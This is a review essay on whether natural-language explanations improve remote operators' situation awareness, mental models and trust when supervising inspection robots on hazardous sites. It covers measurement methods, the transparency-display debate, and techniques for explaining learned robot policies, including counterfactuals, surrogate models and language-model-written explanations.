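# Effects of natural-language explanations on remote operators' situation awareness and trust in robot inspection of hazardous sites

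## Remote inspection and the terms of the question

Remote inspection is the use of robots to examine equipment and structures in places that are dangerous or impractical for people, such as offshore energy platforms, nuclear plants and disaster zones. The robot walks, flies or swims through the site with cameras and other sensors while a human operator supervises it from elsewhere. Operators traditionally steered these robots themselves. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) describe a shift from using the robot as a tool to collaborating with it, in which the operator sets a goal, the robot plans how to reach it, and the operator watches and steps in if something looks wrong. Researchers have therefore built interfaces that tell the operator in ordinary sentences what the robot is doing and, in some cases, why. Whether such sentences improve the operator's grasp of events, understanding of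 the robot and trust in it is an empirical question, and the literature is not always consistent in its use of the terms needed to answer it.

In an invented case, a legged robot is walking a planned route on an offshore platform to read twelve pressure gauges. After the seventh gauge, its walking software scores the wet grating ahead as poor footing. The robot turns aside, goes a short way along a side walkway, finds no dry way back and stops. Its operator, in an office ashore, has a camera feed showing a handrail and some deck grating, and a map showing the robot as a dot. The operator does not know why the robot left the route or why it stopped. The same picture would fit a jammed leg, a lost position fix or a flat battery.

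### What distance takes away

An operator ashore cannot see the water, hear whether the motors are straining or reach the robot's stop button, as a technician on the platform could. In *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) point out that a moving dot on a screen cannot hint at a robot's capabilities the way its body can when it is in the same room. Operators have also rarely designed the robot themselves, and they may have to supervise several that work differently, because no single machine can do every job on a platform.

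The communication link also limits the information operators receive. Underwater vehicles are the hardest case because they communicate by sound, which carries far less data than radio does above the surface. Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) note in *Keep Me in the Loop* that operators of such vehicles often cannot get all the data they need for an informed decision. Contact may also be intermittent, so that the operator sees a problem too late to intervene. A sentence needs a tiny fraction of the capacity that video does, which is one practical argument for using words. Distance also seems to affect trust, since people generally trust remote robots less than nearby ones.

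### Situation awareness and its measurement

Knowing what is going on, in the sense that matters for doing a job, goes by the name of situation awareness. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, set out what they consider arguably the most frequently used model of it, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. It has three levels, and each corresponds to a question that the operator ashore might ask:

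- Perception, or noticing the relevant facts: where is the robot, and is it moving?
- Comprehension, or working out what those facts mean for the task: is the stop a fault or a precaution?
- Projection, or foreseeing what comes next: will the robot read the remaining five gauges before its battery runs down?

With the map, the operator in the example can largely perceive the situation but does not yet comprehend it. Green and colleagues stress that awareness covers the information critical to the task, not everything about the scene. They also cite an experiment in which Endsley found that operators comprehended the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. Inspection robots are moving towards full automation, so operators are likely to need some support from the interface to comprehend the situation.

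Nobody can observe awareness directly. The most respected way to measure it is the freeze technique, best known in Endsley's version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulated task at a random moment, hides the displays and asks factual questions about the situation, then scores the share of correct answers. Robb and colleagues used a similar method to evaluate a chat interface for autonomous underwater vehicles. They paused a simulated mission at set points and asked eight questions spread over the three levels, including how far the mission had progressed and whether the battery would last to the recovery point. "Don't know" counted as a wrong answer. After each answer they also asked whether it had come from the chat, the map display or both, which suggests that participants could still consult the interface during the pause. If so,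 the score partly reflects how easily participants could look facts up, and looking a fact up shows less awareness than already knowing it.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether pausing a simulation to ask questions disturbs the situation awareness being measured. Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) reported two studies in which the questions did not prove intrusive. Sarter and Woods, in a passage reproduced on the page *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, objected that halting a simulation to question a pilot probably disturbs what is being observed. One alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), keeps the simulation running. Operators get a signal that a question is waiting, take it at a quiet moment, and are scored on how long they need to answer correctly. According to Green and colleagues, meta-analyses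 have found both methods reliable and about equally good at predicting performance.

The more serious limitation is practical, because an experimenter can pause a simulator but not a real event such as a gas leak. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* raises the same difficulty about real road traffic. Good measurements of awareness therefore come mostly from simulations. Someone also has to establish, usually by interviewing experts, which facts an operator in a given role needs, and questions written for air traffic control will not suit an inspection round that involves reading gauges.

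Self-rating is much easier to administer. At the end of a task the operator fills in a questionnaire such as the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which covers understanding of the situation, the demands on attention and the attention available to meet them. An operator who never noticed the wet grating, however, cannot lower their rating for missing it. Operators also forget details, particularly after a long mission. Green and colleagues report a frequent criticism that SART largely measures mental workload, and a meta-analysis suggesting that it does not predict scores on factual questions. If a study reports only that operators felt better informed, it is safest to treat the finding as evidence only of how they felt.

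Workload is distinct from situation awareness but affects it. In an experiment on unmanned vehicles performing an inspection task, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by roughly 20% as workload rose. Reading a robot's messages adds to workload, so an interface could in principle reduce some of the awareness it provides.

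Some studies infer situation awareness from performance instead of asking questions, for instance from how quickly the operator responds to a fault or how many hazards the operator detects. This suits field trials because it does not interrupt the operator. But an operator who sends the robot back to its dock whenever it stops will sometimes make the right call without understanding the situation, and one who understands it perfectly may still choose badly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Some earlier estimates of that association may be too high. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticised a synthesis by Endsley for selecting results by their statistical significance,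 which inflates the apparent effect. Better performance is valuable in itself, but it is poor evidence that awareness has improved.

### Mental model, trust and reliance

Situation awareness concerns the present moment. A mental model is the operator's understanding of what the robot can do, how it works and why it acts as it does. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues divide it into a functional part (what the robot does) and a structural part (how it works). The operator ashore might know that the robot avoids bad footing (functional) but not that it judges footing from camera images (structural). Situation awareness and mental models overlap in the literature, and Endsley has at times defined situation awareness as a mental model of the current state of the environment. Keeping them apart is still useful because the operator carries the mental model from one mission to the next but must constantly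 renew situation awareness.

Mental models are hard to measure because they can be incomplete, unstable and even contradictory. In earlier work, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues asked participants, before and after an explanation, to rate statements about their understanding of what a vehicle was doing and why. These self-ratings share the main weakness of self-rated awareness, which is that someone who is confident but wrong about the robot will score well.

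Trust is the willingness to rely on the robot when the operator stands to lose something if it fails. This is close to the definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Lee and See describe in *Trust in automation* (2004) as the most widely accepted. Lee and See prefer to call trust an attitude, to separate it clearly from reliance, which is the operator's behaviour in accepting, checking or overriding the robot. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Hastie, Robb and colleagues, for example, used a 14-item scale that includes an item on the percentage of the time that the robot will make errors. Researchers have to measure reliance from a record of what the operator did.

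More trust is not always better. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the robot is in the case at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a malfunctioning navigation system, which took them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Trust can also be calibrated separately for each of the robot's functions. Suppose the inspection robot walks well but misreads gauges in strong glare. A well-calibrated operator would let it handle stairs on its own but check its readings on sunny afternoons. A single overall trust score could not show whether the operator was making that distinction. Judging calibration also requires knowing how reliable the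 robot actually was, which a questionnaire cannot measure.

Awareness, mental model, trust and reliance can change independently. A message that the robot has five gauges left and 38% of its battery improves the awareness of the operator ashore, but not their mental model of how the robot works. Training on how the walking software chooses footholds improves the mental model but gives no information about where the robot is today. A fluent, plausible sentence could raise trust without leaving the operator better informed, and an accurate one could lower trust by revealing a weakness, which would be good if the operator had trusted the robot too much.

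Reliance depends on more than trust. Lee and See list workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill among the other influences, and describe an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it but lacks the time to engage it. In the robot example, an operator who doubts the robot may leave it to resolve the problem itself because two other robots need attention, and one who trusts it may take over because site procedure requires it. A study that measures one of these four quantities has therefore not measured the others.

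### Status messages and explanations

A status message gives what the robot is doing or what state it is in. An explanation gives a reason why the robot did something, is doing it or did not do it. For the stopped robot, the pairs might run as follows:

| Status message | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The robot has left the planned route. | The robot left the planned route because the grating ahead was wet. |
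| The robot is waiting on the side walkway. | The robot is waiting because it has found no dry way back to the route. |
| The robot has not read gauge eight. | The robot has not read gauge eight because the only way there crosses the wet grating. |

The left-hand column supports perception. The right-hand column can help with comprehension and gives the operator a basis for projecting what will happen next, since wet grating dries but a jammed leg does not free itself. It may also improve the operator's mental model of the robot, because an operator who has read it once will know next time that this robot avoids wet surfaces.

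The field's vocabulary tends to blur the line between reporting what a robot is doing and explaining why. *The ORCA Hub* (Hastie, Lohan and colleagues, 2018), which describes a British research project on robots for offshore energy platforms, separates the question "What are you doing" from the question "Why did you do that?" but describes the answers to both as explaining. The chat interface that Robb and colleagues tested announced arrivals, battery levels and progress. One participant complained that it could report a general electric fault but could not clarify what one was, and the researchers added definitions and explanations of behaviour only in later versions. Hastie, Robb and colleagues give an exchange from the same line of work that does contain a reason. When asked why the vehicle is spiralling up, its interface answers that this is "to do a GPS fix".

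The content of the messages in these studies matters more than what they are called. Much of the evidence cited for explanations comes from experiments with status messages, which can show that sentences help operators keep track of a mission but not that giving reasons helps.

### Programmed and learned behaviour

Whether an interface can give a true reason for a robot's behaviour depends on how that behaviour was produced. A robot's policy is the rule that maps what it senses to what it does. In a programmed robot, a person wrote the policy. The code might contain a line that makes the robot turn aside whenever its estimate of grip falls below a set value. An interface can then look up that line, fill in the numbers and print a sentence.

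Programmed robots can still surprise people. The underwater vehicles that Robb and colleagues worked with, for example, may depart from the provisional plan when currents shift or a sensor detects a new object of interest. Because the software keeps an explicit list of objectives, an interface can retrieve the reason for the change.

Learned behaviour comes from a policy fitted during training to demonstrations or to trial and error. If the inspection robot learned to walk in this way, its avoidance of wet grating is encoded only in the numbers of a neural network, and there is no written rule about water or grip to read out. Somebody has to infer the reason by studying what the robot does in different situations or by building a simpler model that imitates it. For black-box systems such as deep neural networks, Hastie, Lohan and colleagues proposed deriving causal models from the robot's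 behaviour and controllers and using them to answer the operator's questions. Unlike a reason looked up in a written rule, an inferred reason may not be what caused the behaviour. Perhaps the robot turned aside because of glare on the grating and would have done the same on a dry, sunny day. The explanation about water would then be false, even though it fits everything the operator can see.

A learned policy may behave differently on a surface unlike any in its training, so an explanation that was accurate on one part of the platform may be wrong on another. Some robots also keep adapting after deployment, and Chiyah Garcia and colleagues list this continuously changing behaviour among the things that make it hard for an operator to keep an accurate mental model. For example, what an operator learned from last month's explanations about how the robot handles wet grating may now be out of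 date.

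## Three views on whether explanations help

Researchers hold roughly three views on whether a remote robot should give its operator reasons in sentences. Advocates of plain language argue that an operator ashore needs to be told why the robot acts as it does. Advocates of transparent displays argue that the operator needs the right information in whatever form takes the least attention, which is often a picture. Sceptics argue that a fluent explanation of a robot's learned behaviour may be false and still convince the operator.

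### Reasons in plain language

The clearest advocates of explanations in sentences are researchers at the ORCA Hub, the British programme on robots for offshore energy platforms. Hastie, Lohan and colleagues describe the industry's long-term aim as an offshore energy field that people operate, inspect and maintain entirely from the shore. Companies will not send robots to hazardous sites unless their operators trust them, so the researchers wanted robots that an operator could question like a human colleague. They expected explanations of actions and failed plans to encourage adoption and prevent unnecessary aborts. In the platform example, an operator who knew that the robot had stopped because of wet grating would be less likely to call off the inspection round and send out a technician.

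Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie borrow the design theorist Donald Norman's point that designers understand their system well but never talk to its users, who have to work out that understanding from the system itself. Operators of a remote robot have little to work from, and a conversation with it would fill some of the gap. People also already know how to use language, so an assistant that answers questions should reduce the training needed for each new robot. Without one, the researchers argue, only highly skilled operators using several interfaces could run a mixed fleet. Speech can also reach someone whose hands are busy, over a phone or a radio.

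Autonomy strengthens the case for explanations. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams*, point out that an operator who leaves the planning to software still has to approve or amend the plan and answer for the outcome. That is hard without knowing the reasons behind the plan. Some questions an operator might reasonably ask, such as what would happen if the robot took another route, are also difficult to answer with a map. When contact with an underwater vehicle comes and goes, its behaviour may have several possible causes, and words can convey the uncertainty about which is correct.

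Verhagen (2026) argues in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* that people tend to invent beliefs, goals and intentions for a machine that does not explain itself, and that these may be wrong. The operator of the stopped robot will form some theory about the stop whether or not the interface supplies one. Correcting a wrong theory should reduce reliance on the robot in some cases and increase it in others. Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie list over-trust among the problems that understanding prevents. For example, an operator who knows that the robot judges footing from camera images has a reason to watch it more closely at dusk.

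These advocates accept that reading explanations takes effort, but Hastie, Lohan and colleagues argue that the effort is worthwhile when the operator lacks a clear mental model of the robot. By the same reasoning, an operator who has worked with the robot for a year should gain less and may find the explanations repetitive.

### The right information in any form

The case for displays comes largely from military research. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a model of what an interface should convey about an autonomous system, or agent. They define transparency as an interface's ability to let an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Their situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model has three levels of information that the interface must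 supply, corresponding to Endsley's three levels of operator knowledge: perception, comprehension and projection.

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. A map can show much of this. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype in which a possible route appears as a dashed line and becomes solid once the operator confirms it. For the inspection robot, a line could show the route to gauge eight, and a marker could show the robot waiting on the side walkway.

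Level 2 covers why the agent is doing it, including the constraints that shaped its plan. Chen and colleagues give examples of displays that show even this without words, several of them from the designers Kilgore and Voshell. For example, when the software has to choose one of several vehicles for a job, the display draws a vehicle's icon larger the sooner it can arrive, and uses the icon's opacity to show how well its equipment suits the task. The operator can then see at a glance why the software did not choose the closest vehicle. Fuel can appear as a grid of blocks, coloured by plan, with a red line marking the level at which the vehicle must refuel. In the platform example, the map could shade the wet grating as impassable.

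Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen next, the likelihood of success, and any uncertainty. Wide margins around a projected path can show that the robot may not follow it exactly, and bars on a timeline can show how long each task will take. The inspection robot's display could show the time needed for the last five gauges next to the remaining battery time.

One of these designs deals with a lost communication link, a common problem in remote inspection. A red cross on the route marks where contact ended, and a second cross marks the vehicle's original destination. A dashed arrow shows where the vehicle is programmed to go when the link drops, and a circle shows where it will go once contact returns. A small label gives the time. Putting this in words would take several clauses, and the operator would still have to find each place on the map.

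In the SAT model, a reason is one of several kinds of information, and the operator can sometimes do without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which updates the model, therefore treats the three levels as independent. It describes an interface for a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad, with icons for the robot's plan, the main reason for that plan (such as saving time) and the predicted result. The designers intended soldiers to read these at a glance while watching for threats.

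The main argument for showing information visually is that it demands less attention than words. People can pick out differences in size, colour and length almost without trying, but they have to read a sentence. A display also stays on the screen. Chen and colleagues object to drop-down menus because the operator has to remember the values once the menu closes, and a spoken message has the same drawback. They also expected any added information to increase workload, however, and that applies to pictures as well as words.

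*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, distinguishes display transparency, which supports awareness in real time, from explanation, which generally looks back at the reasons for a past decision. The committee expected people in fast-moving operations to base their decisions mainly on the display. Explanations would mostly improve their mental models for next time, because people cannot absorb long ones when they are busy. The committee also cites a complaint that AI systems' explanations have tended to be soliloquies that recount the whole chain of reasoning. That complaint applies much more strongly to a paragraph about foothold selection than to a message that the grating is wet.

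Operators can also build a mental model of a robot without reading explanations. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) proposes showing learners how a robot behaves in different situations, including deliberately poor behaviour, and asking them to reflect on what they think its policy is. If operators did this before a mission, it would take none of their attention during the mission.

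Operators have to learn symbols, however, and here the advocates of plain language have the stronger argument, because a new operator can read "the grating ahead is wet" on the first day. Chen and colleagues criticise an icon that combined five kinds of evidence about trustworthiness, since users would struggle to remember so many combinations and could confuse two that differed in a single detail. They also acknowledge that lines on a map are less useful for abstract constraints.

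### Reasons that persuade without being true

The best-known sceptical argument concerns courts and hospitals. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to using a model that nobody can understand and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model matched the original everywhere, the original would be unnecessary, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the two models agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. Since users cannot tell which, Rudin concludes that they cannot trust the explanations or the model behind them.

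Two models can also make the same predictions for different reasons. Rudin's example is software that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so a simple model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. A judge who relied on that rule as an explanation would be given a reason that played no part in the original calculation. An explanation that attributed a robot's detour to water when glare caused it would contain the same kind of error.

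An explanation may also leave out too much to be useful. Image classifiers often come with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the result. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog whose map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing. Using a second model to explain the first also gives engineers two models to troubleshoot when something goes wrong.

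The National Academies committee gives reasons to think that people often fail to discount weak explanations. It notes, drawing on Lee and See, that people judge an explanation partly by familiar patterns, so a system that talks like a pilot may earn a pilot's trust whatever it says. Explanations also encourage people to treat a machine as a person, especially if it has a voice or calls itself "I". The committee warns that explanations can lead to over-reliance even when they contain no meaningful new information.

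Some of the ORCA Hub's own proposals are open to this objection. Hastie, Robb and colleagues suggested placing a robot with a moving face between the operator and the remote machines, partly because signs of thoughtfulness and confidence could increase trust. But a confident expression is not evidence that another robot can cross a wet deck. However, the researchers also wanted the face to show uncertainty and prompt the operator to take control, which would help prevent excessive trust.

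This criticism applies more directly to how Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) obtained the reasons in *Explain Yourself*. An expert watched recorded missions and explained the vehicles' behaviour aloud, and the researchers turned these comments into a model that could answer "why" and "why not" questions. They saw it as an advantage that the method works with any kind of autonomy, including complex deep models. But with a neural network, the expert is guessing at the reasons from the vehicle's behaviour, and a bad guess can sound as authoritative as a good one.

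Rudin recommends using models that people can read in the first place. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy, and cites her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance and interpreting the results helped the team correct problems in the data and improve its predictions. This evidence only partly applies to robots. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she argues that designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. A robot that chooses footholds from camera images is closer to the vision case. If no readable policy can control the robot's walking as well as an opaque one, the site's owner has to choose between a less capable robot and an imperfect explanation.

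The claim that explanations must be wrong also applies mainly to simple models that imitate an entire policy. A statement about a single event can be true without reproducing everything the robot might do. If a programmed rule sends the robot home at 20% battery, "it turned back because the battery reached 20%" is correct. For learned behaviour, Rudin suggests calling approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. An interface could follow her by reporting that the robot usually turns aside on wet grating, without stating a cause.

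### Common ground and disputed questions

The three views have more in common than the arguments suggest. Nobody defends keeping operators uninformed, and Rudin favours readable models because they provide their own explanations. Chen and colleagues say that transparency should not be expected to raise trust, since a display that shows an agent is unreliable ought to lower it. The ORCA researchers also warn against over-trust, although they write more often about building trust.

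Several authors also hold parts of more than one view. Hastie, Lohan and colleagues allowed for visual explanations and wanted the interface to adapt to the operator's mental load, which they thought pupil size might reveal. Chen and colleagues accept text alongside images, and the 2018 update of their model includes a project in which an agent guiding a convoy gave reasons in its reports. Verhagen considers explanations essential but acknowledges that they can worsen workload. He also cites a finding that fewer than 1% of explainable AI studies test whether explanations work for people. Much of this debate therefore lacks the evidence that could settle it.

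Six questions remain in dispute:

1. **Are the sentences true to the learned behaviour?** Sceptics expect explanations to misstate the cause at least some of the time. Advocates of plain language need them to be accurate enough to act on.
2. **Do explanations raise situation awareness?** They may fill gaps that a map leaves, or take up attention that the operator needs for the site.
3. **Do they raise trust, and is that trust warranted?** A rise in trust counts as a success for an explanation only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it.
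4. **Which content helps?** Operators may benefit most from status, reasons, predictions or estimates of uncertainty, and a combination may be too much to take in.
5. **When should the robot explain?** The National Academies committee reports a split between researchers who want more transparency in real time, because learning systems change, and others who think busy operators can use it only before or after a mission.
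6. **Do the findings carry over to working sites?** An effect in a short simulation may not survive long shifts, poor communication links and operators who know their equipment well.

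## How a learned policy is put into words, and whether the words are true to it

Whether an explanation is true to a learned policy depends largely on how the system produces it. *Self-Explainable Robots in Remote Environments* (Chiyah Garcia, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes an inspection robot that learns its behaviour from an operator and explains it in words. The robot produces each explanation after many processing steps, and an error at any step can give the operator a false reason for the robot's behaviour.

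### Learning a route from demonstrations

The robot, a Husky unmanned ground vehicle, had to inspect set points on an offshore platform. An operator drove it remotely through five demonstrations while watching the feed from its on-board camera. The obstacles moved between demonstrations, but the inspection points stayed the same. Smith and Ramamoorthy developed the learning method on a simulated oil rig (*Semi-supervised Learning From Demonstration Through Program Synthesis*, 2020). In their version, the operator visited four areas in order and then again in reverse. Ten times a second, the software recorded the robot's position, the operator's commands, and images from the on-board camera and an overhead camera.

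The software has to infer the operator's goals, because a recording like this does not include them. It treats the drive as a series of simple controllers, each of which steers towards a single goal with a command proportional to the remaining distance. It estimates both the goals and the constants of proportionality (the gains) with a method called sequential importance sampling. It starts with many guesses, each of which pairs a goal with a gain. At every moment of the recording, it weights each guess by how well it accounts for the operator's command, then draws the next batch mostly from the guesses with the highest weights. Some of the new guesses are slight variations on old ones, while others start afresh in case the operator has changed goals. Most guesses fit badly during a change of goal. Once a single controller fits well, the software records its goal.

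The new guesses about goals favour places close to the robot's actual path and objects that influence a path-predicting network. Smith and Ramamoorthy added the first preference to make the software less likely to mistake an obstacle for a goal. An earlier method without these preferences had placed goals on walls and on objects the robot never visited. The software then separates the areas the operator meant to inspect from points the robot merely passed, and writes the sequence as a short program with loops. An operator who can program could read a whole mission in a dozen lines. The program explains the route but not the reason for a particular detour.

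Detours come from the next stage. The inferred goals label every moment of the demonstrations, for example as part of the drive from area 2 to area 3. The labels matter because the operator might turn left at the end of a corridor on one leg of the mission and right on another. For each label, a deep neural network learns to predict the robot's path over the next five seconds. Smith and Ramamoorthy gave their networks the robot's velocities and a small overhead image centred on it, and trained them on about 11,000 examples. To drive by itself, the robot predicts its path, steers to a predicted position and repeats until it reaches the goal.

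This design makes the explanations more likely to be true, because the software finds reasons by analysing the same network that drives the robot, rather than a second model that imitates it. When a person is driving, the same analysis gives only what Smith and Ramamoorthy call an educated guess about what influenced that person.

### From a predicted path to a sentence

To find out which objects affect the predicted path, the software covers part of the overhead image with a black patch the size of the robot and runs the network again. It repeats this across the whole image and marks areas as influential where the patch changes the path a great deal. It then detects the objects in the image and keeps those in strongly influential areas.

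Two choices in this procedure affect what the operator is told. Smith and Ramamoorthy set the cut-off for "influential" at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, because lower values let in patches that were not objects and higher ones removed every object. They also left out any object not visible to the on-board camera. But the network uses the overhead view, so the explanation could omit something behind the robot that affected the network's output. The black patch is another weakness, because the training data contained no black squares and the network may be reacting partly to the square itself.

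A more natural test is counterfactual analysis, which means changing something in the scene to find out what the robot would have done. In one of Smith and Ramamoorthy's examples, a green barrier blocked a passage and the network predicted a U-turn, as the operator had done there in the demonstrations. With the barrier edited out of the image, the network predicted that the robot would carry on.

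In this invented example, a Husky is driving down a corridor with a barrier ahead and a crate against the right-hand wall. The table gives the predicted position in metres to the left of the corridor's centre line. The forward distances are the same in every case.

| Seconds ahead | Scene as it is | Crate removed | Barrier removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
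| 3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

Removing the crate hardly changes the path. Removing the barrier straightens it, and the straight-line distance between the predictions with and without the barrier is about 2.4 metres, compared with 0.1 metres for the crate. The interface can therefore print "Turning left to avoid a barrier" and leave out the crate.

The comparison supports the claim that this robot would not have turned left here without the barrier, but it does not show which feature of the barrier mattered. If every barrier in the demonstrations was green, the network may have learned to turn away from green shapes, and the robot might drive into a grey barrier. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what its human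 teacher thinks it has learned. The word "avoid" could widen that gap by suggesting that the robot generally goes round obstacles.

Editing images by hand is slow, so Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, built a network that searches for the edit automatically. The user specifies the path that they would have liked the robot to take, and the network looks for a small, realistic change to the scene that would produce it. It does this by minimising a weighted sum:

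α × (change to the image) + β × (lack of realism) + γ × (distance between the predicted path and the desired path)

The weights set how much each term counts. Without the first term, the network could redraw the whole platform, and without the second, it could add patterns that no camera would record. For a hallway blocked by a barrier, the network drew two barriers with a gap between them. The predicted path moved closer to the desired one but did not match it. Smith and Ramamoorthy attribute this to the demonstrations, none of which included a barrier on only one side of the hallway. Such an explanation is therefore approximate and limited to scenes that resemble the training data.

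The same study included a test with a physical robot arm, which had to move along a row of objects to reach a target and stopped whenever the next object was too far away. The search network's solution was to add a cube to fill the gap. When the researchers put a real cube there, the arm reached the target. This result is much better evidence than a plausible sentence, because the explanation led to a prediction that could have failed. The physical test was also necessary because the search had used a neural network trained to approximate the arm's controller, not the controller itself.

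The final step in the 2021 system fills in templates. The interface reports the robot's heading, the objects that influenced the prediction, the current behaviour and the mission status. It infers the behaviour from the predicted path and the positions of the influential objects, and produces sentences such as "Turning left to avoid a barrel" or "Making a u-turn towards South-West goal". The second is closer to a status message with a destination, while the first gives a reason. Chiyah Garcia, Smith and colleagues present the counterfactual analysis separately, as a way to tell the user what would have to change for the robot to follow a given path, so the reason seems to rest on the black-patch analysis. The interface could therefore attribute a turn to a barrel that happened to lie in an influential part of the image, even if something else caused the turn.

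Nobody knows how often that happens. Chiyah Garcia, Smith and colleagues left the evaluation of the explanations to future work, so they did not measure how many of the sentences were correct or whether operators understood the robot better after reading them.

### Reasons from an expert

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues took a different approach with MIRIAM, a chat interface for autonomous underwater vehicles. They turned the expert's spoken commentary described earlier into a decision tree, a branching series of conditions that ends in possible reasons for the vehicle's behavior. When an operator asks why the vehicle is doing something, the software compares the tree with the mission's status and history and assigns a probability to each reason that fits. The wording of the answer reflects whether confidence is high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%).

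*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), which also compared different amounts of detail, includes a sample dialogue in which an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. The interface offers two reasons with medium confidence: the vehicle may be getting a GPS fix before a survey, or it may be moving to a safe depth. When the operator asks again, the vehicle has reached the survey area, and the interface gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. This approach suits underwater work, where data arrive slowly and unreliably. The researchers chose templates over more varied wording because their users, such as the military and energy technicians, disliked variability and already worked with standard phrases.

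However, the percentages show only how well each of the expert's reasons fits the data received so far, not whether the expert was right about the vehicle. If the expert's tree lacks the true reason, the interface can rule out all but one of the listed reasons and report that false one with high confidence. New data from the mission would not reduce this risk, which is greatest for a neural network because the expert can only guess at its reasons.

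### Surrogates and fidelity

With a surrogate model, explanations come from the robot's recorded behaviour instead of an expert's opinion. Engineers collect many examples of what the policy senses and does, then fit a simple model, often a decision tree, to reproduce its choices. The interface reads the reason for a choice from the branch the tree followed. Gavriilidis's thesis, *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, applies this approach to robots for underwater exploration and pipeline inspection, and reports that it approximated their autonomy satisfactorily.

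An ordinary decision tree picks from a list of actions, such as left, right or stop, but many robots output continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle. In *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) used linear model trees, which have a linear equation at the end of each branch instead of a fixed action. They showed on two robotic applications that these trees can be used to answer counterfactual questions.

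How far an operator should believe a surrogate depends on its fidelity, which is the share of states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action:

fidelity = (states in which both choose the same action) ÷ (all states tested)

When a policy's outputs are continuous, someone also has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same, such as two paths that stay within 20 centimetres of each other.

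A single figure for fidelity can be misleading, because most of what an inspection robot does is routine. Suppose engineers test a surrogate for the legged robot on 1,000 states, of which 50 are dangerous, such as wet grating near an edge:

| | States tested | Same action | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 920 | 97% |
| Dangerous | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The surrogate matches the policy in 95% of states overall, but it is wrong in two out of five dangerous states. Operators are also more likely to ask for an explanation when the robot does something odd, which tends to happen in unusual places. If half of their questions concerned dangerous states, the surrogate would match the policy for only about 78% of the explanations they read. Engineers can reduce this problem by testing rare states separately and collecting more examples of them, but an offshore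 platform may offer few safe opportunities to do so.

Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity may give a false reason for the policy's choices because, as Rudin objects, two models can make the same choices for different reasons. A surrogate that responded to water and a policy that responded to glare would choose differently only on dry grating in bright sun or wet grating under cloud. A good test therefore has to include states in which one possible cause is present without the other.

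### Explanations written by a language model

Templates can be limiting because someone has to anticipate every kind of sentence. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) consider several methods limited in this way, including Hayes and Shah's 2017 method for explaining robot controllers. In Zhang and colleagues' own method, a language model writes the sentence from a surrogate model of the policy. They tested it mainly in a simulated search-and-rescue task, in which an engineer clears rubble from a grid of rooms and a medic treats the victims.

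The method has three steps. First, the software trains a decision tree to imitate the robot's policy. Because the tree makes mistakes, it reaches states that the policy rarely visits, so the software records what the policy would do there and retrains the tree on the larger set. Second, when someone asks about an action, the software extracts the branch of the tree that led to it. Third, it gives the language model this branch, a description of the task and a few examples, and the model writes an explanation.

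Omissions from the branch can also be informative. An earlier version, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), instructed the language model that the robot might not be behaving optimally and that information missing from the branch might not have affected its decision. If the medic leaves a room with a victim in it and the branch does not mention that victim, the model should infer that the victim played no part in the decision.

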